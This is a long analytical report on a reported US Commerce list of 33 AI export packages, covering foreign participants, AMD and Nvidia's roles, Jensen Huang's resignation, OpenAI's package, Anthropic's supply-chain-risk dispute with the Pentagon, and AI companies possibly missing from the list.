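Four foreign companies reportedly appear in the 33 packages, and there may be others. Commerce has apparently not said publicly whether any of them is a National Champion Enterprise. The table gives the most likely layer for each, based mainly on its usual business.

| Company | Home country | Likely layer | Target market | NCE status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN | Saudi Arabia | Hardware | Unconfirmed | Not public |
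| NTT | Japan | Unclear | Unconfirmed | Not public |
| Cohere | Canada | Models, perhaps applications | Unconfirmed | Not public |
| SAP | Germany | Applications | Unconfirmed | Not public, probably unnecessary |

SAP is the simplest case because it needs no exception to supply applications. It would need one only if it also supplied most of the hardware or its own AI models, and Amazon has other partners for both. SAP can serve any market that Amazon's package covers, while an NCE can fill its special role only in its home country, so a foreign company without the status can have a wider reach than one with it.

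HUMAIN, an AI company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025, is a national champion in the ordinary sense. It reportedly belongs to three packages led by the chip designer AMD, and its existing work with AMD suggests that it supplies computing power. In August, Cisco (2026) announced that HUMAIN was serving customers from Saudi data centers with AMD's chips and Cisco's network equipment. The three companies plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. Their joint venture aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026).

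Whether HUMAIN needs the exception may depend on how the customer pays. Suppose a Saudi ministry has $100 million to spend on computing. If it buys servers for its own building, most of the money goes to AMD and the company that assembles the machines. HUMAIN might earn only a small fee for installing them, and would then be an ordinary member of the consortium. If the ministry instead rents the computing from HUMAIN, HUMAIN receives the full $100 million contract, even though it has spent much of the money on AMD's chips. HUMAIN would then look like the largest hardware supplier, because the hardware layer includes cloud services and the call values services at their contract price. The call does not explain how to treat chips that a cloud company has already bought, so the same machines could lead to different answers about whether HUMAIN needs the exception.

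Because of the home-country limit, HUMAIN could be an NCE in all three packages only if all three are for Saudi Arabia. In a package for Egypt, for example, it would need a smaller role. According to Cisco's announcement, HUMAIN's customers are in the kingdom "and beyond", and it isn't clear how the limit applies to an Egyptian customer who rents computing in a Saudi data center. Since the call sets the limit by the country a package is intended for, the buyer's location probably matters more than the data center's.

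The menu doesn't show whether Commerce made an exception for NTT, Japan's largest telecommunications group. NTT operates data centers and networks, installs computer systems for other companies and has developed its own language models, called tsuzumi, so it could fit into several layers. It would need the exception to be the main supplier of data centers or models, and could have that role only in a package for Japan. It could supply applications or a minor share of the hardware in any market without an exception.

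### Cohere and the rule on model ownership

Cohere is the hardest case because its main products are AI models, the part of a package with the strictest ownership rule. The Toronto company sells mainly to businesses and governments. AMD (2025) announced that customers could run Cohere's Command models and North, its platform for office work, on AMD's chips. If the export package resembles that offer, Cohere supplies the models and possibly the applications.

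North alone would cause no more difficulty than SAP's applications. The Command models could enter a package in three ways.

The simplest way for Cohere to qualify would be for Americans to own and control at least 51 percent of it. Its Canadian headquarters would not matter, because the rule for model developers is about ownership, not location. American companies including Nvidia, AMD and Salesforce have invested in Cohere, but recent deals have moved it away from an American majority. Cohere has not published a full breakdown of its owners.

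In September, Cohere agreed to merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Cohere (2026) presented the result as the first "transatlantic sovereign AI solution". The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026). *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (中财网, 2026) reported that the Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, planned to invest €500 million. In late October, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reported that the Canadian government was also investing, and that Cohere had promised to stay Canadian in return. The government's investment was part of a financing round that Cohere said could reach $7 billion.

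New foreign investors can push a company below the threshold even if no American sells a share. Suppose Americans owned 60 percent of Cohere before the round, and the company then issued new shares to Canadian and German investors that made up 20 percent of the enlarged company. The American stake would fall to 48 percent (60 percent of the remaining 80 percent), below the threshold. Cohere would still qualify if the new investors took no more than 15 percent. The actual effect cannot be calculated because the companies did not disclose how much each participant contributed, as *KORREKTUR* (2026), a corrected item on the German site FinanzNachrichten, pointed out.

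Cohere would also have to be under American control. A promise to the Canadian government to stay Canadian is hard to reconcile with that condition, even if American investors hold most of the shares. Cohere signed the merger agreement and announced Ottawa's investment after applications had closed but before Commerce published its selections, and the call does not specify when officials should measure ownership. Still, Cohere very probably did not qualify as an American-owned company in November, and it may not have done so in June either.

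The second way is through the special rule for open-weight models, which would let Cohere remain Canadian if an American-owned company made its models usable in the package. AMD or another American member of the consortium could do this. 中财网 describes Cohere's Command models as open source and says customers can install them on their own systems. Cohere still could not have owners from countries of concern, but it probably has none, given its known investors.

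Cohere released the weights of its Command A model in 2025 for noncommercial use only, so a company that wanted to sell it in a package would have needed a separate license from Cohere. The call does not define "open-weight", but the model probably still counts, because people can download it and the rule contains nothing about licenses. However, the package would not fit the rule if Cohere's own engineers fine-tuned and supported the model, even though they know it best.

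The third way is the NCE exception, which would let Cohere supply its models regardless of who owned the company and use its own staff for all the work. But the package would have to be for Canada, and Commerce would have to accept that having a Canadian developer in the main model role advanced American interests. A plausible argument is that Ottawa would otherwise choose a system with fewer American parts, while this package would at least run on American chips.

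After the merger, Cohere could perhaps argue that Germany is also its home, since it will have a headquarters in Berlin. The call refers to a single "home country" without defining it. Its other rules depend on where a company is incorporated and has its main place of business, which would favor Canada. The merger also still needed regulatory approval in September, so this argument would have been weak in the first round.

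If the Cohere package is for Canada, either the NCE exception or the open-weight rule could explain why it includes Cohere's models. If it is for any other country, the NCE exception is almost certainly unavailable, and the open-weight rule is the most likely explanation. Commerce could settle the question by stating which rule it applied.

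## Nvidia and AMD

AMD is reportedly in 15 of the 33 packages, including the one with Cohere, as the leader of 11 and a partner in four. Nvidia sells far more AI chips than AMD but is reportedly in only 11 packages, as the leader of one and a partner in ten. AMD leads more packages mostly because of how the two companies arranged their applications.

These counts are unconfirmed, but they fit the totals IANS gave. If AMD leads 11 packages, the other 18 lead companies share 22. Each of them leads at least one, which leaves four, so at most four of them can lead more than one. AMD and a few others leading more than one package would match the "several" that IANS reported.

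### AMD's 11 packages

AMD reportedly leads eleven packages, ten with one main partner each and one that is a broad alliance. The contributions in the table are inferences from what each partner usually sells.

| Main partner | Packages | Partner's business | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN | 3 | Saudi AI company | Data centers |
| Cohere | 1 | Canadian developer of AI models | Models, perhaps applications |
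| Dell | 1 | Servers and other computers | Servers containing AMD's chips |
| Hewlett Packard Enterprise | 1 | Servers and network equipment | Servers and networking |
| Liquid AI | 1 | American developer of small, efficient AI models | Models |
| NTT | 1 | Japanese telecommunications group | Unclear |
| OpenAI | 1 | AI models | Models, perhaps applications |
| Vultr | 1 | American cloud company | Rented computing power |
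| Broad alliance | 1 | Various | Unconfirmed |

AMD already did business with most of these companies. It had invested in Liquid AI and Vultr, as it had in Cohere. The Saudi data centers in Cisco's August announcement use AMD's Instinct MI355X chips for AI work and its EPYC processors for general computing. The applicants seem to have turned existing commercial ties into export offers.

AMD and Dell are probably not the only companies in their package. They can easily supply the hardware, but neither is known for AI models or office software. To cover all five layers, the package must include other companies or rely on something modest, such as the small open models that AMD has published. Buyers can probably tell from the name "AMD with Dell" who will deliver the servers, but little about the rest of the system.

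It is also unclear why HUMAIN needed three packages. The American AI Exports Program lists packages for global, regional or country-specific markets, so the three could be for different markets. They could also be different sizes of the same system, or the same data centers with different models.

### Nvidia's alliance

Nvidia took the opposite approach and reportedly put more than 50 companies into a single package. It could supply much of the package alone, since it sells chips, network equipment and software for running AI, and publishes its own models under the name Nemotron. But a foreign ministry would still need other companies to build the servers, run the data center and supply the applications. With so many members, the package is probably more a catalog than a finished product, and the ministry would have to choose among competing suppliers before buying anything.

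Nvidia is more prominent than its single lead role suggests, because it also supplies a part in ten other packages, reportedly including Amazon's. In those packages another company deals with the customer, as in much of Nvidia's ordinary business.

The size of this alliance also weakens the most likely explanation of the Journal's "more than two dozen" companies, which is that its sources counted every company in any role. Nvidia's package alone would have taken that count past 50, so "more than two dozen" would be an odd description unless about half of the alliance's members are foreign. The sources may instead have counted the 19 leaders and a handful of prominent partners such as Anthropic.

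### What the counts measure

AMD appears in 15 packages and Nvidia in 11, so together they appear in at most 26, and at least seven packages name neither company. If neither company joined a package that the other leads, they can overlap only in the four packages where AMD is a partner, so at most 11 packages name neither. Those packages may still contain AMD or Nvidia chips, inside another company's servers or cloud service.

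The number of packages a company leads is a worse guide to its importance. The International Trade Administration's April call described the task as selecting "industry-led proposals", so companies decided how to divide their products among applications. Officials did not ask for 11 packages from AMD and one from Nvidia. If AMD had combined all its partners in one application, Commerce would have published 23 packages instead of 33, with the same companies and products. The list could have passed 80 if Nvidia had filed separately with each of its partners, although many of those pairs would have struggled to cover five layers.

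AMD had good reasons to file separately, including the treatment of foreign companies. HUMAIN, NTT and Cohere are from three different countries, so AMD could not have used the National Champion Enterprise exception for all of them in one package. This could account for five of the 11 packages if Commerce made exceptions for them.

Separate applications also limit the damage from one partner's problems. Commerce had warned that one member's legal trouble could keep a whole package off the menu. If, hypothetically, each company independently had a 1 percent chance of such trouble, the risk would be about 2 percent for a package with two members and 39 percent for one with 50 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The real difference is probably smaller, because officials might ask a large consortium to drop the troublesome member, but Nvidia still took on more of this risk than AMD did.

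AMD may also have had a commercial motive. It is trying to catch up with Nvidia and benefits from being easy to find, and a foreign buyer reading through the menu will see it leading every third package. Nvidia hardly needs the publicity, so it could avoid the paperwork for ten more applications and rely on other companies to include its chips.

The government appears to have found both companies acceptable, but the counts don't show that it preferred AMD. AMD persuaded the commerce secretary 11 times that a package was in the national interest, which is only weak evidence of a preference. The packages all include AMD's chips, so after officials had accepted them in one package, they had less to decide about the next. AMD may also have filed applications that failed.

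The count could still affect sales, because a trade official who goes through the menu with a foreign buyer will mention AMD often. AMD has that advantage because it chose to file so many applications, and Nvidia could try to match it in a later round.

### Jensen Huang's resignation

Nvidia's place on the list drew attention mainly because its board had opened an independent investigation in the preceding week. The board acted on Sunday, November 8, after news reports that Jensen Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort.

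The reports concerned Huang's relationship with a Chinese technology executive who worked for Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner. Unnamed US officials reportedly believed that the executive was a Chinese spy, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026), on the trade news site CRN. The board's statement described Huang as a target and did not accuse him of passing on secrets. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Opens Inquiry as Singapore Police Investigate Megaspeed* (2026) reported that police in Singapore were investigating Megaspeed at the time.

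On the day it opened the investigation, before there were any findings, the board also said that it had no reason to believe that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised. Two days later, Nvidia's independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to conduct the investigation.

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on November 12, effective immediately. Nvidia named Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive and began looking for a permanent successor. It also appointed its first board chair, Harvey Jones, who said he expected customer commitments and product plans to continue uninterrupted.

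Nvidia announced the resignation without giving a reason. Martin noted that the announcement came one day after The New York Times reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive who reported directly to Huang. A relationship with a subordinate is a serious matter for a board whether or not a foreign government is involved, so the resignation does little to confirm the spying allegation.

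Under the program's rules, a change of chief executive did not affect Nvidia's eligibility. The tests for a lead company concern where it is incorporated, where it does business and who owns it. Officials could have considered the allegations when assessing security risks, but Commerce's published example of a disqualifying problem was a criminal investigation or indictment over export controls. The board's inquiry was private, and the Singapore police were investigating Megaspeed, so neither clearly fits that example.

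Officials had probably finished most of their review by the time Huang left. Applications had closed on June 30, more than four months before the board acted, and Commerce published the list four days after he left.

Leaving Nvidia out at that stage would have been awkward. Commerce could have withheld the one package that Nvidia leads and published the other 32. But if officials had decided that Nvidia was a security risk, they would have had to explain why its chips were acceptable in ten packages led by other companies, or else withhold those too. That would have removed a third of the list, including Amazon's package.

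Before the resignation, Nvidia resellers told CRN that a few customers were uneasy about the security implications and that at least one was delaying a purchase until it knew more. A foreign ministry might have the same worry. Designation could reassure it that the US government still trusted Nvidia, but would not resolve the questions that Kim's investigation was meant to settle.

### Objections and the administration's response

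It is unclear whether any official or member of Congress objected to Nvidia's inclusion. EconoTimes reported on November 9, before the list appeared, that a House briefing with Huang had been proposed but not confirmed. On November 19, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentioned predictions of intense congressional oversight of how the administration was handling the diversion of advanced chips to China, but these predictions concerned export controls rather than the designation.

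The administration's public position on Nvidia also has to be pieced together. The Journal reported, in Stan's summary, that the plan for "national champions" showed the administration pressing ahead with its technology strategy despite the turmoil at Nvidia. That was the newspaper's interpretation, not a reply to critics. Stan quoted Lutnick as calling the United States the global leader in "trusted SI" when the list came out, but Lutnick was speaking about American technology in general and did not address Nvidia's troubles.

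The administration's actions are more informative. Commerce issued a rule on chip exports at almost the same time as the list. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal. Later in the month, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Commerce had put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List. American companies generally need a license to supply anyone on that list. Commerce cited concerns about advanced AI chips being diverted to China.

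Commerce was therefore promoting Nvidia while restricting a company that had been Nvidia's partner. The two decisions are compatible if officials were mainly worried about where the chips ended up, rather than about Nvidia as a supplier, but they have not publicly given that explanation.

Nvidia also made its position easier to defend after the list appeared. Jones said on the company's November earnings call that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him (Barua, 2026, *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang's return, sets up oversight committee*). The administration no longer faced the prospect of promoting Nvidia abroad with Huang back in charge. But if Kim's investigation found that secrets had reached China, Commerce would have to reconsider its judgment of Nvidia in all 11 packages.

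## OpenAI and Anthropic

The Wall Street Journal named OpenAI and Anthropic together as future "national champions", and both sell access to large AI models, mostly by subscription. On the official list, OpenAI leads its own package and supplies parts of several others, while Anthropic leads none and is reportedly a partner in two. When Commerce published the list, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply-chain risk.

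### OpenAI's one-company package

OpenAI is reportedly the only member of the consortium it leads. Its package consists of ChatGPT Work for offices, Codex for writing and editing software, and ChatGPT Edu for universities and schools. OpenAI runs all three itself, so a foreign ministry that bought the package would get accounts for its staff but no hardware.

A company can meet the hardware requirement without selling chips or servers. In its April call, the International Trade Administration asked for products or services that perform the function of each layer. One company may cover every layer, and cloud services count as hardware. A ChatGPT subscription includes the use of the computers that ChatGPT runs on, which apparently satisfies the requirement.

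The table shows how OpenAI's services could fill the five layers. OpenAI's application may have divided them differently.

| Layer | What OpenAI could offer |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Use of the data centers that run its services |
| Data | Tools that connect a customer's files to ChatGPT and prepare them for the model |
| Models | Its GPT models |
| Security | Access controls, encryption and monitoring for misuse |
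| Applications | ChatGPT Work, Codex and ChatGPT Edu |

The three products fit the applications layer most easily, because the call's examples include government administration, software engineering and education, which match them almost exactly. Data is the weakest fit, because "data pipelines and labeling systems" suggests tools a customer would use to build its own AI. Commerce had promised to interpret the layers broadly, and OpenAI probably benefited from that in the data layer.

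The hardware layer is harder to explain, because the largest supplier in each layer has to belong to the consortium, and OpenAI rents much of its computing power from companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. Suppose a ministry pays $10 million a year for ChatGPT Work, and OpenAI spends $4 million of that on rented computers. If Commerce goes by whom the ministry pays, OpenAI supplies everything, but if it goes by who provides the computers, the cloud company is the main hardware supplier and has to join. OpenAI has no partners in this package, so Commerce apparently went by the customer's contract, unless OpenAI runs these services mainly on its own machines.

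Under the same reading, HUMAIN, the Saudi company in three of AMD's packages, would need the National Champion Enterprise exception whenever it rents out computing power.

OpenAI also had to be at least 51 percent American in ownership and control, because it owns the models. After its 2025 reorganization, its nonprofit foundation and Microsoft together held slightly more than half of the company. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so the exact figure when it applied is uncertain, but Commerce evidently accepted it.

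By applying alone, OpenAI avoided negotiating with partners and the risk that a partner's legal trouble would cause the application to fail. But the package adds little to what OpenAI already sells. Organizations in many countries could already subscribe to ChatGPT, so they mainly gain the American government's involvement in the sale. A government that wants the computers in its own building has to look at other packages.

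### What OpenAI's role in AMD's package means

OpenAI is also a partner in packages that other companies lead, including Amazon's and one of AMD's. Commerce reportedly added a caveat that the AMD package does not imply that OpenAI's models run on the buyer's premises or on AMD's hardware, because a buyer could reasonably expect servers with AMD's chips and OpenAI's models already installed.

OpenAI has good reason to keep its best models out of customers' buildings. It keeps the weights of these models secret, and anyone who obtained them could copy the models and run them without its permission. The weights would be harder to protect in a foreign ministry's server room than in a data center OpenAI controls.

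The caveat leaves open what the buyer gets. The package could combine AMD servers for the customer's own work with ChatGPT as a separate online service. The servers could also run gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025, which are less capable than its leading models. Or OpenAI could use AMD's chips in its own data centers and serve the customer from there. This is plausible too, because the two companies agreed in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips. Given the caveat, a buyer cannot infer any of these arrangements from the names on the package.

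The April call defines a full-stack package as "an integrated offering" but doesn't specify how closely the layers must fit together. If AMD's hardware and OpenAI's models never have to work together, the package could amount to two separate products under one menu entry, and Commerce could still accept it without breaking its own rules.

The difference is decisive for some buyers. If a government loses its connection to OpenAI, or OpenAI ends the service, the AMD servers will keep working but ChatGPT will stop. A government that bought the package to depend less on foreign companies would then get only part of what it wanted.

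### Anthropic's two partner roles

One of the two packages that reportedly include Anthropic is AMD's broad alliance. Who leads the other is unclear.

Anthropic's business ties are not enough to identify the package. Amazon is the most obvious candidate because it is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through its cloud, but the five partners reported for its package include OpenAI and not Anthropic. Nvidia's alliance is also possible, since it has more than 50 members and Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic. A package led by Microsoft, Salesforce or Snowflake would also make sense, since all three offer Claude to their customers.

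Claude could also reach foreign buyers through packages that don't name Anthropic as a partner. Salesforce's package uses outside models as well as its own, and Stan did not say which ones. Salesforce already lets customers use Claude in Agentforce, so Claude may well be among them. Applicants did not have to describe outside model suppliers, so a package can apparently also include models from developers it doesn't list.

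Anthropic's two roles only partly match the Journal's report that the administration would name it. Anthropic does seem to be on the list, but the other four companies in the story, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, all lead packages. Stan put Anthropic in her headline beside Nvidia and OpenAI, so readers would have expected the three to have similar standing.

The Journal's story may have included Anthropic because its sources were counting some partners as well as leaders. Anthropic may instead have been due to lead a package and lost that role shortly before the announcement, but there is no evidence of this.

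### The supply-chain-risk dispute

The US government normally labels a company a supply-chain risk when it fears that an adversary could use the company's products for sabotage or spying. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the label to Anthropic over a contract dispute.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful" purposes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026). The designation bars the Pentagon from using Claude and limits defense contractors' use of it. SiliconANGLE dates the designation to February in one passage and March in another, perhaps because Hegseth announced the decision before formally making it.

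Anthropic was concerned that this wording would allow the government to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. A promise to obey the law did not settle this, because some uses Anthropic opposed might be legal. The company wanted specific assurances on both points.

The government refused any restrictions and later argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This argument does not depend on any foreign adversary. Armed forces that rely on Claude also rely on Anthropic to train and update it, and a company that objects to certain operations could change how the model behaves or withdraw it at a critical moment.

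Every developer of such models can change them, including OpenAI, which the Pentagon included in the May 2026 agreements that left Anthropic out. The government could answer that Anthropic was more likely to interfere because it had said openly which uses it would not support. But that answer brings the designation close to a punishment for what the company had said, which became a central issue in court.

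In May, SiliconANGLE wrote that the Pentagon was reportedly still using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding unknown flaws in software. If so, at least some officials thought the model's value outweighed the risk. The risk could still be real, but this use makes a complete ban harder to defend.

Anthropic sued in March over two parallel designations that the government had made under different laws. In August, a federal court in California found one of them to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. The California ruling did not free Anthropic from this second designation.

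On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A rehearing would normally put the case before all the court's active judges instead of a panel of three. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

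### One government, several positions

Commerce published its list in the same month, so it was offering foreign governments packages that reportedly included Anthropic while another department treated the company as a security risk.

The two positions can be reconciled because the Pentagon's designation concerns what the American military and its contractors use, while the exports program concerns what foreign customers buy. A foreign tax office, for example, may be well served by software that is unsuitable for planning a military operation.

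Commerce had to consult Hegseth, as secretary of war, before it designated an export package, so the Pentagon had a chance to object to the two packages that included Anthropic. It is unclear whether the Pentagon did. It may have raised no objection because the packages were for foreign buyers, or Lutnick may have overruled its objection.

The government's argument in court could also be awkward for American officials who sell these packages. If a developer's influence over its models is a danger to the customer, a foreign government has reason to worry about every American model on offer, including those in OpenAI's package, which OpenAI runs itself. It would also have reason to worry that Washington could pressure the developer. American officials could reply that most civilian work is less sensitive than military work, but the call's examples of applications include defense.

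Much of the American government outside the Pentagon is still an Anthropic customer. On October 27, Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40 percent discount for government customers under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies. Anthropic said that about 500 federal, state and local organizations were using Claude, and that weekly users of Claude for Government, its version for public agencies, had increased about eightfold since February, around the time the dispute with the Pentagon became public.

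Anthropic estimated that the government would save $1 billion. At a 40 percent discount, agencies would save that much by paying $1.5 billion for purchases worth $2.5 billion at full price. The agreement does not commit agencies to spend anything, so the actual savings depend on future use. The agreement came about a month after the appeals ruling and three weeks before the export list, so Commerce was not the only civilian part of the government working with Anthropic during the dispute.

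### Why Anthropic leads no package

It is unclear whether Anthropic applied to lead a package. The International Trade Administration's total of 78 applications does not show who filed them, and a company that Commerce turned down could keep the rejection private.

The five-layer rule probably does not explain Anthropic's absence. If OpenAI could qualify alone, Anthropic could very likely have put together a similar application. It is an American company with customers in many countries, and it sells Claude to offices, a coding agent called Claude Code, and a version of Claude for universities. These are close equivalents of the three products in OpenAI's package, and Anthropic also runs them as services on computers that it largely rents.

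Anthropic may have chosen not to apply. As a partner in another company's package, it could get its models included without managing a consortium or being Commerce's main contact, and it already sells Claude through several large cloud companies. It may also have expected the Pentagon to oppose any application in its own name. However, applying alone would have been fairly little work for a company of its size, and the rules allowed it to lead one package while being a partner in others.

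Export controls could have interfered with an application from Anthropic. In mid-June, the government imposed them on the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing national security. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers. Commerce was still accepting applications at the time, so for about two weeks Anthropic could hardly have offered foreign buyers its best products.

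Commerce then relaxed the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). It lifted the restrictions after a review, Miller (2026) reported on June 30 in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Applications for the exports program closed at 5 p.m. that day in Washington, and Miller's story appeared at 8:31 p.m., although Commerce may have told Anthropic earlier.

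The timing of the controls doesn't establish that they kept Anthropic from applying, though it is suggestive. The program had been open for more than ten weeks when the government imposed them. The controls covered two named models, so Anthropic could perhaps have based an application on older ones. It could also have applied with the new models and explained the problem, since the call asked every applicant to identify products that might raise export-control questions.

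Commerce may instead have refused an application from Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. But Commerce reportedly accepted Anthropic as a partner in two packages, so a refusal on security grounds would need explaining. Perhaps officials were more comfortable with Anthropic as one supplier among many than as the company responsible for a whole package, a distinction the rules allowed them to make.

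Any application from Anthropic could also have been incomplete, withdrawn or still under review in November. If it was under review, Anthropic could still become a lead company without reapplying. Anthropic could also seek a lead role for a single foreign deal through the on-demand route.

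## Notable AI companies missing from the list

Anthropic is not one of the lead companies, but it reportedly supplies parts of two packages. Google, Meta, SpaceX and other large AI companies that have not come up in reports of the announcement may also be involved. So far there is no good evidence that any of them is missing altogether.

"Missing" can mean that the Journal did not name a company, that the company leads no package, or that no package includes it. The Journal did not name most of the companies on the list, and a company that leads no package may still supply one led by another company. A company is off the list only if no package includes it, and that is the hardest to establish.

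### Twelve companies to check

According to Stan's summary, the Journal's story named five of the more than two dozen companies. It did not name AMD, which reportedly leads more packages than any other company, so Google's absence from the story does not show that Google is missing from the list.

More is known about the lead companies. IANS counted 19 on the published list, and none of the 14 known leaders is among the twelve companies in the table below. At most five of the twelve can therefore be leaders, assuming that the eight leaders known only from reports really are leaders. Commerce's menu names all 19, so readers can check any particular company there.

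Nvidia's alliance reportedly has more than 50 members, and AMD's broad alliance may also be large. News coverage has named few of the members, so any of the twelve could be a partner in either alliance.

In the table, "open" means that there is no confirmation either way.

| Company | Main AI business | Named by the Journal | Leads a package | Partner in a package | Tie to a company on the list |
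|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Models, cloud computing, chips | No | Open | Open | Salesforce offers its Gemini models |
| Meta | Models, consumer apps | No | Open | Open | Amazon and Microsoft offer its Llama models |
| SpaceX | Models, through its merger with xAI | No | Open | Open | Microsoft has offered its Grok models |
| Oracle | Cloud computing, databases | No | Open | Open | Rents computing power to OpenAI |
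| Palantir | Data analysis for governments and companies | No | Open | Open | Works with Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | Rented computing power | No | Open | Open | Nvidia owns part of it |
| Scale AI | Data labeling | No | Open | Open | None that stands out |
| Databricks | Data storage and analysis | No | Open | Open | Microsoft sells its service on Azure |
| Intel | Processors | No | Open | Open | Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise use its processors |
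| Qualcomm | Chips | No | Open | Open | Agreed to supply HUMAIN with AI chips |
| Cerebras | Very large AI chips | No | Open | Open | Agreed to supply OpenAI with computing power |
| Reflection AI | Models | No | Open | Open | Nvidia invested in it |

These commercial ties make some companies more likely partners, but they do not prove that a company is on the list. CoreWeave is probably the most likely member of Nvidia's alliance, because it built its business on renting out Nvidia's chips. Cerebras is a less natural fit because it sells chips that compete with Nvidia's.

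Press releases are further evidence, since a company that wins a place has a reason to announce it. Armada announced its place on the day the selections were made public, and Salesforce announced its own three days later. Google does not appear to have announced a place or commented on the program. Its silence is weak evidence that it leads no package, because selection was much bigger news for a small company like Armada than it would be for Google. It is even weaker evidence that Google is not a partner, because partners have less reason to issue a press release.

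### The Pentagon and White House groupings

Google and SpaceX both belong to two other groups of AI companies that worked with the federal government in 2026.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI products on classified systems. SiliconANGLE reported that military personnel would access the products through GenAI.mil, an internal portal that more than 1.3 million of them had already used.

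The other group formed around safety. Six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Together, the two groups contain nine companies:

| Company | Export list | Pentagon agreement | White House safety commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Leader and partner | Yes | Yes |
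| OpenAI | Leader and partner | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Leader | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Leader and partner | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Partner | No | Yes |
| Google | Open | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Open | No | Yes |
| Reflection AI | Open | Yes | No |

Apart from Microsoft's lead role, the roles on the export list come from unconfirmed reports. If those reports are right, Nvidia and OpenAI are in all three groups. Google and SpaceX would also be in all three if any export package included them.

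The five companies known to be on the export list are the five that the Journal named. This is perhaps the best available clue that some of the other four are missing. A reporter picking the most famous names from the full list would probably have included Google, and perhaps Meta and SpaceX, if they were on it. But the Journal's sources may have disclosed only some of the names, and later coverage has also concentrated on a few companies.

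Membership in one group doesn't reliably predict membership in another. Anthropic, for example, is reportedly on the export list despite its dispute with the Pentagon. The groups also had different purposes, so a company could easily suit one and have no interest in another. The Pentagon was buying products for its own use, the White House wanted safety commitments, and Commerce was reviewing offers that companies had put together for foreign buyers.

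Google's other government work makes a general falling-out with the administration unlikely. Google, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium for the Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up scientific research with AI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Google is also a technology partner for America.gov, a federal website that uses Gemini and aims to help 100 million people get government services faster (Kelly, 2026, *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov*). None of this shows that Google wanted American trade officials to help sell its products abroad.

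### Did they apply?

Neither Commerce nor any of the twelve companies appears to have explained an absence from the list. The International Trade Administration did not name the companies behind the 78 applications. Any explanation is therefore an inference, and the company it concerns may turn out to be on the list.

The simplest explanation for an absence is that the company did not apply. This is especially plausible for Reflection AI as a possible lead company. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it in 2024, and it had not announced a commercial product by May 1, 2026, a month into the application period, according to SiliconANGLE. It would have struggled to affirm that it had the experience abroad that this role requires. It could have joined another company's package more easily, but would still have needed something to offer. It planned to release a large language model, so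 it may be a stronger candidate in a later round.

Meta also had little reason to lead a package. It earns almost all its money from advertising and has never sold computing services to governments on a scale close to Amazon's. Other companies can already build products on the Llama models Meta has released for download, so an export package could include a Llama model even if Meta had no interest in the program.

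It is harder to explain why Google would not have applied. It designs AI chips, runs a large cloud service, trains Gemini, and sells security products and office software. If OpenAI could fill all five layers alone, Google could too. Google might have worried that foreign governments that want more independence from Washington would distrust a product that American officials promoted. But Amazon and Microsoft have many of the same customers, and both took part.

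Oracle is in a similar position. It rents out computing power, sells databases and business applications, and offers other developers' models through its cloud. It would have needed a model developer as a partner, but it already works with several. If Google or Oracle leads no package, the five-layer rule is probably not the reason.

### Delay or refusal

Google, Oracle or SpaceX may have applied and still be waiting for an answer, since Commerce has not accounted for 45 of the applications.

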